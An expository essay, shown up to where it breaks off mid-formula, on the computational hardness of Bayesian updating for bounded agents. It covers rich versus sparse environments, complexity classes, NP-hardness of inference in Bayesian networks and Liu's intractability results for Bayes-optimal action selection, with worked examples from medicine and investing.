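# Rich and sparse environments: when the computational cost of Bayesian learning matters for bounded agents

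## What does an agent have to compute to learn by Bayes' rule?

Bayesian learning means revising degrees of belief in light of new evidence, using a rule of probability theory whose core ideas go back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763. Philosophers treat the rule as a standard of rational belief, and economists build it into their models of how traders and other decision makers learn. Most of these accounts describe an ideal Bayesian, an agent that always holds the exact probabilities the rule prescribes and uses no time or computation to get them. Real learners, whether people, firms or computer programs, are bounded agents. They have limited time, memory and computing speed, and they need a certain number of steps to apply the rule.

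In *Hardness of Learning in Rich Environments and Some Consequences for Financial Markets*, Bhattacharya (2021) called an environment sparse if an agent has time for an exhaustive calculation in it, and rich if only fast procedures finish in time. He argued that the difficulty of Bayesian learning matters in rich environments but hardly matters in sparse ones. To judge that claim, we need to know what the calculation involves and what computer scientists mean by a hard calculation.

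### States, beliefs and evidence

A Bayesian model starts from a set of variables, each with at least two possible values. In a model of a financial market, the variables might be the traders' actions, their private information and the price. A state of the world assigns a value to every variable. The joint distribution assigns a probability to each state, and the probabilities sum to 1. In Bhattacharya's model, these probabilities come from a historical database large enough that past frequencies can be used for them. An agent observes one variable, such as the size of an order, and wants to predict another, such as the value of the asset.

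The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update into simple operations on the list of states. The agent sets the probability of every state that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The probabilities before the evidence are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. If one surviving state was twice as probable as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards, which seems right because the evidence is consistent with both.

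For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the operations amount to

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

where the bar means "given". Bayes' theorem is the same formula with the numerator written differently:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Rescorla (2024) works through a medical case in *Bayesianism*. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient tests positive. The numerator in Bayes' rule is the chance that a person is sick and tests positive, which is 0.95 × 0.025 = 0.02375. The denominator is the overall chance of a positive result, which adds the chance that a person is healthy and tests positive, giving 0.02375 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725. Dividing gives a posterior probability of about 33% that the patient is sick. The patient is probably healthy, because healthy people are so common that false positives outnumber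 true ones.

### Summing over everything else

The denominator in the medical case was a sum over the values of a variable other than the test result. Such sums are where the cost of Bayesian learning comes from. Bhattacharya's illustration uses two biased coins whose joint probabilities the agent already knows:

| | Coin 2 heads | Coin 2 tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin 1 heads** | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| **Coin 1 tails** | 1/4 | 1/12 |

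To get the probability that coin 1 shows heads, the agent adds the two cells of the table in which it does, 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. This is marginalisation, summing a joint probability over all values of the variables one is not asking about. Updating uses the same operation. If the agent learns that coin 2 came up heads, it divides 1/6, the joint probability that both coins show heads, by the marginal probability of heads on coin 2, which is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The posterior for heads on coin 1 is 2/5, down from the prior of 2/3.

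With three coins, the chance of heads on coin 1 is a sum over the four combinations of the other two. With four coins, the sum has eight terms. Each added coin doubles the count, so n coins need 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. (Bhattacharya's introduction gives 2ⁿ, but his series of 2, 4 and 8 implies 2ⁿ⁻¹. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) The table below compares this growth with that of n³, for a machine that does a billion additions a second.

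| Coins (n) | n³ | Terms in the sum (2ⁿ⁻¹) | Time to add the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 512 | half a microsecond |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 537 million | half a second |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 18 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 20 trillion years |

A procedure that took n³ steps would handle a hundred coins in a thousandth of a second. Computing the sum on a machine a thousand times faster would allow only about ten more coins in the same time. The table of joint probabilities also doubles in size with each coin, so an agent with many variables would run out of memory before it started to add.

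### How independence removes the sum

An agent can sometimes find a probability without summing over the whole table. Suppose three fair coins are tossed independently, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8. To find the chance of heads on coin 1, the agent can hold the other two coins fixed at heads and compare only two cells of the table, which gives 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. Fixing them at tails gives the same answer. This works because independence makes each joint probability a product with one factor per coin, and the factors for coins 2 and 3 cancel from the numerator and denominator. The calculation takes one addition and one division however many coins there are.

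The shortcut is reliable only when the coins are independent, and those in the earlier two-coin table are not. The correct probability of heads on coin 1 is 2/3, but an agent who wrongly assumes independence gets 2/5 by holding coin 2 at heads, or 6/7 by holding it at tails.

An agent can save work even if only some of the variables are independent of each other. Bhattacharya gives an example with three variables, where the first is heads or tails, the second up or down, and the third left or right. The standard calculation of the probability of heads given "up" adds two terms in the numerator and four in the denominator, and gives 2/5. An agent who fixes the third variable at either "left" or "right" needs only two terms in the denominator and gets the same answer. This works because "right" is exactly twice as probable as "left" whatever the values of the other two variables, so the third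 variable is independent of them.

A weaker relation, conditional independence, is more common. Two variables are conditionally independent if they carry no information about each other once certain other variables are known. Suppose the patient in Rescorla's example takes a second test with the same error rates, and that the two tests err independently. A positive first result raises the chance that the second will be positive from 7.25% to about 34%, because it makes the disease more likely. But if the patient's true condition were known, the first result would add nothing to a forecast of the second.

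A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows that records facts of this sort. Here it has three nodes, one for the disease and one for each test, with an arrow from the disease to each test and none between the tests. An arrow marks a direct dependence, and arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Once its parents' values are known, a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. The joint probability of a state is therefore the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values.

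This saves a lot of space. The network for two tests needs five numbers: the rate of the disease and, for each test, the chance of a positive result with and without it. The full table has eight cells. With twenty tests, the network needs 41 numbers and the table has 2,097,152 cells. Updating also takes little computation. After two positive results, the agent multiplies 0.025 × 0.95 × 0.95 for "sick" and 0.975 × 0.05 × 0.05 for "healthy", then divides the first product by the sum of both to get a posterior of about 90%. Each further test adds only two multiplications to this calculation, but would double the size of the full table.

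### Easy problems and hard ones

Computer scientists rate a procedure by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, here the number of variables, n. Growth is polynomial if the time rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each added variable multiplies the time by a constant factor, as with the coins. Bhattacharya calls a procedure an easy solution if its running time is at most polynomial, and a hard solution if its running time outgrows every polynomial. Hard solutions typically involve an exhaustive search.

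These labels apply to procedures, and a problem that one procedure solves slowly may be solved faster by another. For the patient with twenty tests, an agent could sum over two million cells or multiply along the network and get the same answer. So the fact that the number of cells doubles with each test does not by itself prove that Bayesian updating is hard. Proving that requires a result about every possible procedure, and the usual tools are the classes P and NP.

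P contains the problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions some procedure can check in polynomial time. Checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer an instant. But there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one that works.

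A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time procedure unless P equals NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*).

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no procedure for an NP-hard problem can be both correct and fast on every input. That leaves open how many inputs are hard and whether an agent will ever meet one. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing software works fine on the problems people care about. Updating in the network with one disease and twenty tests is easy, and would remain so even if updating in general were NP-hard.

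A hard problem may still take less than exponential time, since some running times outgrow every polynomial but grow more slowly than any exponential. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables each. It is as hard as anything in NP, and a well-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), held that it takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the conjecture with a subexponential procedure found by one of the company's AI models. OpenAI announced a similar procedure at about the same time. So far this changes very little for a bounded agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and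 clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input.

### Why theorists use the ideal

Two disciplines took the ideal Bayesian as their model of learning despite the computation it requires. Epistemologists did so mainly because they have arguments that any other way of holding beliefs is defective. The best-known argument uses bets. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation, and who therefore regards $75 and $30 as fair prices for bets that pay $100 if the claim is true and if it is false, respectively. The agent pays $105 for the two bets and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true. Similar arguments support updating by Bayes' rule, and other philosophers replace the bets with a proof that, for any incoherent beliefs, some coherent alternative is more accurate in every possible state. All of these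 arguments are contested. A more modest reason is that two short rules account for a wide range of sensible practice, such as raising confidence in a theory more when it predicts surprising evidence than when it predicts expected evidence.

Economists want to model choice as well as belief. An agent with posterior probabilities can weight the value of each outcome by its probability and take the action with the highest expected value. Rescorla calls this maximisation a linchpin of economics. He also distinguishes three uses of the Bayesian ideal. A theorist may use it to work out how a rational agent would proceed, a practitioner may use it as a guide, as searchers did to find the wreck of Air France 447, and a scientist may use it to describe how people or machines actually reason. Computing costs are not an obvious objection to the first use, but they matter for the other two because a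 guide must be possible to follow, and a description is wrong if the agent could not have done what it describes.

Some philosophers have long objected that the ideal is too demanding for human beings, because it requires beliefs of unlimited precision that fit together perfectly, and certainty about every logical truth. The coin example shows that meeting these requirements takes time. The rules of probability require the belief in "coin 1 shows heads" to equal the sum of the beliefs in all the states where it does. The ideal Bayesian's beliefs always meet this condition, but a bounded agent with a hundred coins has to do the addition.

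The economist Liu (2026) says in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that the standard assumption requires decision makers with infinite computational power. He adds that they seldom start with the probabilities they need. An investor may understand how a firm's condition, its accounts, its managers' choices and the audit together produce a published report, but still have to work out how likely that report would be if the firm were sound and how likely if it were failing.

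Bhattacharya explains why economic models rarely run into this difficulty. In the classic models of trading between informed and uninformed investors, everyone already knows which variables are independent of each other. For example, it is common knowledge that the orders of people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset are independent of its value. The theorist's assumptions keep the calculation short, whereas a trader in an actual market would have to discover the independence from data.

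## What makes an environment rich or sparse?

Bhattacharya calls an environment rich if it separates hard solutions from easy ones, and sparse if it does not. What separates them is computing time. In a rich environment, an easy solution finishes soon enough to be useful and a hard one would take impossibly long. In a sparse environment, the agent can afford either. He sets this out in a table with four cells:

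| | Sparse environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy solution** | feasible | feasible |
| **Hard solution** | feasible | infeasible |

Time is a natural dividing line because a hard solution usually gives the right answer eventually. A hard solution is typically an exhaustive or "brute force" search, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as listing every possible solution and testing each in turn. The search just takes longer than an easy solution, which is a problem only if the agent has to act before it finishes.

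Bhattacharya concludes that the hardness of Bayesian learning matters in rich environments but little in sparse ones. A rich environment causes trouble only if the agent has nothing better than a hard solution. With the network of medical tests, for example, an agent has an easy solution and could handle a hundred results in about two hundred multiplications.

Half of the conclusion is true by definition, since a sparse environment is one in which the agent can compute the hard solution in time. The other half needs evidence that Bayesian updating is hard and that the agents we care about live in rich environments. Bhattacharya offers proofs that updating is hard. He cites modern financial markets, particularly high-frequency trading, as rich environments, but he doesn't give a number of variables or a deadline at which an environment becomes rich. We can estimate these thresholds with some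 arithmetic.

### Where the boundary lies

Suppose an agent can carry out s steps per second and has t seconds before it must act. It can then afford B = s × t steps. With n variables of two values each, an exhaustive search visits 2ⁿ combinations, so it finishes in time if

n ≤ log₂ B.

An easy solution that takes nᵏ steps, for some fixed power k, finishes in time if

n ≤ B^(1/k).

The environment is sparse for this agent if both solutions finish. It is rich if n is larger than log₂ B but no larger than B^(1/k).

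A machine that does a billion steps per second can check about 2³⁰ combinations in one second, so a one-second deadline puts the boundary at about 30 variables. Fifty variables would take 13 days, according to Memorial University's *Worst-Case Time Complexity*, and sixty would take about 37 years. These times are double those for the coins, where the sum covered only half of the table. An n³ solution would handle sixty variables in about a fifth of a millisecond.

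The table below shows roughly how many variables each method can handle by various deadlines, at the same billion steps per second. Adelphi University's *Growth Rates* has the same figures for exhaustive search at deadlines of up to a minute.

| Time available | Steps | Exhaustive search (2ⁿ) | Easy solution (n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 millisecond | 1 million | 20 | 100 |
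| 1 second | 1 billion | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 billion | 36 | 3,900 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 trillion | 42 | 15,000 |
| 1 day | 86 trillion | 46 | 44,000 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 55 | 316,000 |

An agent with a year to compute has about thirty billion times as long as an agent with a millisecond, but it can exhaustively search only 35 more variables. Mertens (2002), in *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, explains that an exponential procedure puts a hard limit on the size of problem one can solve. If a problem of size n can only just be solved in the available time, one of size n + 1 takes twice as long and can't be.

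Faster machines shift the boundary just as slowly. The University of British Columbia's *Computer Science CS211* reproduces a table from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson, with times for a machine doing a million steps per second. Exhaustive search over sixty variables would take that machine 366 centuries, and a machine a thousand times faster would still need 37 years. The speed-up lets exhaustive search handle only about ten more variables in the same time, as with the coins, but it raises the number an n³ algorithm can handle in one second from 100 to 1,000.

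In the top row of the table, where the agent has only a microsecond, both methods stop at about ten variables. There is no rich range, because any problem the agent can handle by one method it can also handle by the other. Richness in Bhattacharya's sense appears only once the agent has enough time for the easy solution to handle more variables than the other method.

### Rich for whom?

The boundary depends on the agent's speed and deadline as well as on the number of variables, so the same world can be rich for one agent and sparse for another. In a market with 40 relevant variables, exhaustive search takes about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. This market is sparse for an analyst who has an hour to value the asset, and the hardness of Bayesian updating doesn't matter in practice. But a market maker who has to quote a price within a second can't finish the search, and needs an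 easy solution or a substitute.

The number of questions matters too. If the market maker must update a thousand times per second, each update gets a millisecond, and the boundary falls from 30 variables to 20. This may be why high-frequency trading is a convenient example for Bhattacharya. He describes it as an environment with a dense number of inputs, but it also leaves very little time per decision, and either property alone would make an environment richer.

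For a person working by hand, the rich range is narrow. At one step per second, an hour allows 3,600 steps, enough for 11 variables by exhaustive search or 15 by an n³ method. The environment is therefore rich for that person when it has 12 to 15 variables. With more than 15, neither method finishes within the hour. Some problems are too large for any plausible machine to search exhaustively. For example, 300 binary variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

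It would therefore be more accurate to call a problem rich or sparse for a given agent than to call an environment rich or sparse outright. Other theorists of bounded agents build this in from the start. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, begin with an agent that evaluates every available option and picks the best. This works if there are few options. If there are very many, the agent can inspect only a tiny fraction of them, and the size of that fraction depends on the agent's own limits. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, likewise defines small and big worlds by how complex the environment is relative to the decision maker's cognitive ability. (The statistician Leonard Savage's older term "small world" means a simplified decision problem in which the agent has laid out all the relevant possibilities beforehand.)

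Whether a solution is easy or hard depends much less on the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in running time, so a solution that is easy on one machine is easy on the others. Two agents with different computers will therefore agree about a solution's row in Bhattacharya's table, though they may disagree about its column.

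Memory can also run out. If each probability takes eight bytes, a joint table for 30 variables fills about 9 gigabytes, and one for 40 variables about 9 terabytes. The analyst with an hour would have time to search 40 variables but might not have enough memory to store the table. Still, it seems reasonable to use time as the dividing line between rich and sparse environments. An agent that stores the distribution compactly, as a Bayesian network, can compute each cell as needed and then discard it. This greatly reduces the memory needed, but a search of every combination still takes 2ⁿ steps.

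### A different sense of "rich"

Researchers who study how people search use "rich environment" to mean one in which good outcomes are common. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and Moreno-Bote, 2022), participants spent a few coins on sample apricots from 10 or 32 imaginary suppliers, then bought 100 apricots from the supplier they judged best. On average, 25% of a supplier's apricots were good in the "poor" environment, 50% in the "neutral" one and 75% in the "rich" one. Participants generally sampled fewer suppliers in the neutral and rich environments than in the poor one, but their sampling hardly differed between neutral and rich.

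Richness in Vidal and colleagues' sense does not affect how long a calculation takes. The choice of suppliers and the range of budgets were the same in all three of their environments, and only the quality of the fruit varied. A market with five variables and plenty of good investments would be rich by their definition but sparse by Bhattacharya's. The closest thing to Bhattacharya's distinction in the fruit experiment is the number of coins, which limits how much of the market a participant can examine. With two or three coins, people sampled nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With the largest budgets, they sampled only about 0.4 suppliers per coin and learned more about each.

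### When an easy solution is too slow

Easy solutions are not always feasible in rich environments, contrary to the upper right cell of Bhattacharya's table and his general claim that a polynomial solution is feasible whether the environment is rich or sparse. A procedure that takes n¹⁰ steps for n variables is polynomial and so counts as easy, but with 100 variables it needs 10²⁰ steps, which take about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. In one second it can handle only seven variables, fewer than exhaustive search can. Exhaustive search is faster for any number of variables from 2 to 58, and with 58 it already takes nine years.

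It seems better to add a further category for environments in which the agent can finish neither the hard solution nor the easy one. The cell would be correct if an environment counted as rich only when the easy solution finishes, but environments in which no solution finishes would then be neither rich nor sparse as Bhattacharya's table describes them. His definition makes them sparse, because they don't separate hard solutions from easy ones, but his table lists hard solutions as feasible in all sparse environments.

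A procedure that counts as hard can also be the faster one in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a procedure that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps, which counts as hard because its running time outgrows every polynomial. With 30 million variables it would finish in about a second, while an n³ procedure would take some 850,000 years. An agent facing a problem of that size should use the exponential procedure.

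These cases arise because complexity theorists call a family of problems "easy" or "hard" according to how running time grows as the problems get larger without limit, whereas an agent faces a problem of one particular size. At that size, only the actual number of steps matters. A procedure whose running time grows slowly may still require a huge fixed number of steps, and the problem may be small enough that a fast-growing procedure takes few.

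Computer scientists answer these objections largely with evidence from practice. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) concedes that a procedure taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But polynomial procedures have so often been the practical ones that theorists became comfortable treating "polynomial" and "practical" as equivalent. Mertens adds that finding a polynomial procedure usually takes some mathematical insight into the problem, and that this insight tends to yield a small exponent, typically 1, 2 or 3. Exponents above 10 are rare and come up in esoteric problems.

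*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) supports this with historical examples. For linear programming, the problem of maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, the earliest method takes about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. The first polynomial method took about n⁴ steps, multiplied by the length of the input, and was too slow for practical use. Later methods lowered the power to 3.5, 3, 2.5 and, by 2020, about 2.38. For factoring polynomials, the power fell from 8 to 6 to 3. In both cases the hard part was getting from exponential to polynomial time, and improvements came more easily after that. For every power k, some problems provably need at least nᵏ steps, but the proof constructs these problems specifically to be slow, and they have no other known use.

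Ladha and colleagues count a solution as easy if it takes a polynomial number of steps, rather than setting a fixed limit such as n² or n³, because feasible procedures ought to remain feasible when an agent combines them. If a procedure takes n² steps and runs another n² procedure at each of them, the total is n⁴. That exceeds either fixed limit even though both parts are within it, while a polynomial procedure that runs other polynomial procedures is still polynomial.

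This reply is convincing for well-known problems in computer science, but weaker for a bounded agent. Specialists have worked on linear programming for decades, while a trader may be stuck with the first polynomial method that anyone found. *Galactic Algorithms* (2010) uses its title term for procedures that have excellent running times on very large inputs but that nobody uses in practice. So the table is a good guide if the easy solution takes something like n² or n³ steps with a modest fixed overhead. Otherwise the agent has to compare the actual step counts with its deadline.

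### Many possibilities do not make a problem hard

The number of possible states in an environment determines how long an exhaustive search takes, but not whether an agent needs one. An environment with very many possible states is therefore not necessarily rich, or difficult for the agent.

A driver wants the shortest route between opposite corners of a town whose streets form a square grid, ten blocks on each side. The streets differ in length. Bousquet-Mélou, Guttmann and Jensen (2008), in *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square*, report that about 1.57 × 10²⁴ routes between these corners never visit the same junction twice. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 50 million years.

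A method published by Edsger Dijkstra in 1959 finds the shortest route without trying them all. The driver's computer keeps a record of the shortest distance found so far to each junction, starting with zero for the corner where the trip begins. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick the junction with the smallest recorded distance among those not yet settled.
2. Mark that distance as final.
3. Check whether going through this junction gives a shorter way to any of its neighbours, and if so update their records.

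The distance in step 2 is final because any other route to that junction would pass through an unsettled junction at least as far away, and no street has negative length. The computer settles each of the 121 junctions once and looks at each of the 220 streets at most twice. Settling a junction rules out every longer route to it, along with all the complete routes that begin that way.

For a map with n junctions and m streets, this method's running time grows as m + n log n, or on the order of a thousand steps for the town. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, reduced the expected time to m + n log log log n for maps with only two-way streets. The triple logarithm grows so slowly that this is barely more than the time needed to read the map.

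The length of an exhaustive search can also be a bad guide to which of two problems is harder. Mertens compares the assignment problem with the travelling salesman problem. In the assignment problem, a manager gives one task to each of n workers, at the lowest total cost. There are n! possible assignments (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) of the n tasks, and a known method finds the best in about n³ steps. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest tour that visits n cities and returns home. There are (n − 1)! tours, fewer than the number of assignments by a factor of n, yet nobody has found a polynomial-time procedure that always gives the shortest one. The two problems are almost identical mathematically, except that the salesman's tour must form a single loop.

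The same is true of Bayesian learning. As in the medical tests example, an agent can avoid computing nearly all of an enormous sum if the variables form a simple network. But a small number of states doesn't guarantee that learning is easy. Liu proves that choosing the best action by Bayes' rule is intractable whenever no single action is best in every state, and that this can be true even with few actions, states and signals. The difficulty can come from a single signal that is hard to interpret, such as a company's published report.

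## How hard is Bayesian updating, and does approximation help?

Bhattacharya's argument that updating is hard starts from the long sum in the coin example. He generalises the example in Proposition 1, where the number of elementary operations in Bayes' rule grows exponentially with the number of variables if every variable may be correlated with every other.

The number of additions needed to update grows exponentially with the number of variables, but that doesn't make updating a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. The input here is the full joint table, which has 2ⁿ cells for n two-valued variables. Adding up half of the cells takes less work than reading all of them, so the running time is linear in the size of the table, and the agent's first problem is storing a table that large.

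To show that updating itself is hard, a theorist has to describe the world briefly and then prove that the answer still takes a long time to compute. A Bayesian network is one such description. In the example with twenty medical tests, 41 numbers did the work of a table with two million cells. A program that simulates the world is another. Researchers have proved hardness results for both. (Bhattacharya's main theorem is about searching data for independences, which is a separate task from updating once the agent knows them.)

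### Exact inference in a Bayesian network

Gregory Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in a small network, so that a probability in the network determines whether any assignment satisfies the formula. Liu cites the result as a clear example of how much the representation matters.

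Take the formula "(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)". A network for it has these nodes:

1. A, B and C are fair coin tosses, each true with probability 1/2.
2. Each clause has a node with arrows from its three variables. The node is true with probability 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A final node, Y, has arrows from both clause nodes and is true exactly when both of them are.

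The eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely. One makes the first clause false (A and B false, C true) and another makes the second false (A true, B and C false). The other six make Y true, so its probability is 3/4. For a formula with n variables, the probability of Y is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time algorithm that computed exact probabilities for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

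The argument would fail if the network were as large as the full joint table. A single node Y with all 400 clauses as parents would need a table of 2⁴⁰⁰ rows, so the construction instead joins the clauses two at a time along a chain. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses then gives a network of 899 nodes. About 4,900 numbers describe this network completely, while its joint table would have about 4 × 10²⁷⁰ cells.

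Updating in the same network requires counting. If the agent learns that Y is true, its posterior for B is the share of satisfying assignments in which B is true. In the example, B is true in four of the six, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting solutions appears to be harder than finding one. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, recall Seinosuke Toda's theorem that a fast way of counting would also give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP.

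Cooper's theorem applies to networks in general. The medical network is easy because each test has only one parent. Exact inference also remains fast in any network whose treewidth, a measure of how close it is to a tree, is low enough.

### When the agent only has to choose an action

An investor needs to know whether to buy, and rarely needs a very precise posterior to decide. Liu asks whether choosing the best action is any easier than computing the probabilities, using a small, fixed decision problem with a few states, a few actions, and known prior probabilities and payoffs.

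Any difficulty must then come from the evidence. Liu models the source of the evidence as a sampler, a circuit of logic gates that takes the true state and a string of random bits (the seed) and outputs a signal. For the investor, the circuit would represent how a firm's condition, accounts and audit produce its published report. The agent gets the circuit diagram and one signal, and must choose an action using a rule that Liu calls a selector. He counts a selector as tractable if it always finishes in time polynomial in the combined length of the diagram and the signal.

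The agent can quickly simulate a signal by fixing a state, tossing coins for the seed and running the circuit. Working backwards from a signal is harder, because the agent needs the probability of that signal in a given state, which is the share of seeds that produce it. A seed of r random bits has 2ʳ possible values, and trying them all is slow. The difficulty of updating therefore depends on whether there is a faster way to find that share.

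Liu's Theorem 1 shows that, assuming P differs from PP, a tractable selector that always picks a Bayes-optimal action exists if and only if one action is best in every state. PP is a class of problems that includes majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. If one action is best in every state, the agent can take it and ignore the signal. In every other decision problem, any given tractable selector chooses suboptimally for some samplers.

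A small case shows why. A firm is sound or failing with equal probability. The investor earns 2 for an action that matches the firm's condition and 1 for the other action. Now take any logical formula and build a sampler with only two signals, "high" and "low". The sampler draws a random assignment and tests it on the formula:

| | Firm is sound | Firm is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Assignment satisfies the formula** | high | low |
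| **Assignment doesn't satisfy it** | low | high |

Let z be the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. A sound firm sends "high" with probability z and a failing firm with probability 1 − z. Since the two conditions are equally likely, the posterior probability that the firm is sound after "high" is

z / (z + (1 − z)) = z.

The investor should therefore treat the firm as sound exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. A selector that always got this right would solve majority satisfiability.

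Liu's proof extends the idea to every decision problem in which no action is always best. He finds two beliefs on either side of a point where the best action changes, and builds a sampler whose posterior moves from one to the other as z rises. He also adjusts the sampler so that the posterior never equals the switching point, where both actions would be optimal and we could learn nothing about the formula from the selector's choice.

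The proof needs only two possible signals (Liu's Corollary 1), but it depends on cases where z is very close to 1/2. With 100 variables in the formula, z can exceed 1/2 by as little as one part in 2¹⁰⁰. After "high", treating the firm as sound earns 1 + z on average and treating it as failing earns 2 − z, so the wrong choice loses the difference, 2z − 1. An investor who tossed a coin in such close cases would be irrational by the Bayesian standard but would lose almost nothing.

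### Good enough after every signal

Liu next requires only that, after every possible signal, the agent earn at least a fraction c of the highest expected payoff available. The investor can meet this requirement for c = 1/2 without any computation, because every action earns between 1 and 2.

Theorem 2 shows that, if P differs from NP, no deterministic, polynomial-time selector can guarantee more than the agent could get by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action. For the investor, this rules out even a guarantee of 51%. Lowering the agent's standards therefore doesn't make the computation tractable until they are so low that the agent can meet them without the signal.

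The proof shows how a 51% selector would solve any satisfiability problem:

1. Take a formula and set its first variable to true, then to false. This gives two shorter formulas, F and G.
2. Build a sampler that draws a random assignment. It outputs "high" if the firm is sound and the assignment satisfies F, or if the firm is failing and the assignment satisfies G. Otherwise it outputs "low".
3. Ask the selector what to do after "high". If it treats the firm as sound, discard G. If it treats the firm as failing, discard F.
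4. Repeat with the formula that is left, until every variable has a value. Then check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the original formula.

Step 3 never discards the only satisfiable formula. Suppose F can be satisfied and G can't. Then only a sound firm can send "high", so treating the firm as failing would earn 1 out of a possible 2, or 50%. The selector always earns at least 51% of what is possible, so it must treat the firm as sound, and the agent keeps F. The final assignment therefore satisfies the original formula if any assignment does, and the agent finds it with n calls to the selector instead of searching through 2ⁿ assignments.

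An investor can guarantee more without updating by randomising. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions gives an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever the firm's condition, which is 3/4 of the best payoff. Liu shows that guaranteeing any more than this is also intractable, under the slightly stronger assumption that RP, a class of problems with fast randomised solutions, differs from NP.

Lowering the required payoff removes the close decisions, but the proof now relies on signals that may almost never occur. If exactly one assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies F and none satisfies G, "high" appears about four times in 10³¹ trials. An agent that misreads this signal loses half of its possible payoff on that occasion, but the effect on its average payoff is negligible.

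### Good enough on average

The natural remedy is to judge the agent by its average payoff over all signals. An investor who ignores the report earns 1.5 on average, and one who knew the firm's condition would earn 2, so ignoring the report guarantees 3/4 of the ideal Bayesian's payoff. In Theorem 3, Liu proves that no deterministic polynomial-time selector can guarantee a larger fraction for every sampler, assuming BPP differs from SZK.

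BPP contains the problems that a randomised procedure can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. SZK contains the problem of telling whether two samplers have nearly the same outputs or almost entirely different ones. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in SZK are outside BPP, partly because several cryptographic systems would be insecure if every problem in SZK had a fast solution.

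Suppose the firm's report comes from the first of two samplers if the firm is sound and from the second if it is failing. If the samplers' outputs are almost entirely different, the report almost always reveals the firm's condition. An ideal Bayesian would then earn nearly 2, and a selector that guarantees 80% of that would earn nearly 1.6 or more. If the outputs are nearly the same, the report carries almost no information, and no selector can earn much above 1.5. We could therefore distinguish the two cases by simulating the selector many times and averaging its payoffs. Theorem 4 extends the result to selectors that make random choices and miss their target with some fixed probability.

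This loss would show up in the investor's account. A bounded agent may be stuck near 1.5 where an ideal Bayesian would earn almost 2. But the proof uses reports with an exponentially large number of possible versions, and Liu's own Proposition 1 shows what happens without them. He gives the agent a simple sampling method:

1. Before the real signal arrives, simulate the sampler N times in each state and record the signals.
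2. When the real signal arrives, count how often it came up in each state.
3. Use these frequencies as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule and take the action with the highest expected payoff. If the signal never came up, take a default action.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the method earns at least a fraction c of the ideal Bayesian's average payoff if

N ≥ [2U²C / ((1 − c)²V²)] × (K ln a + ln(2/δ)),

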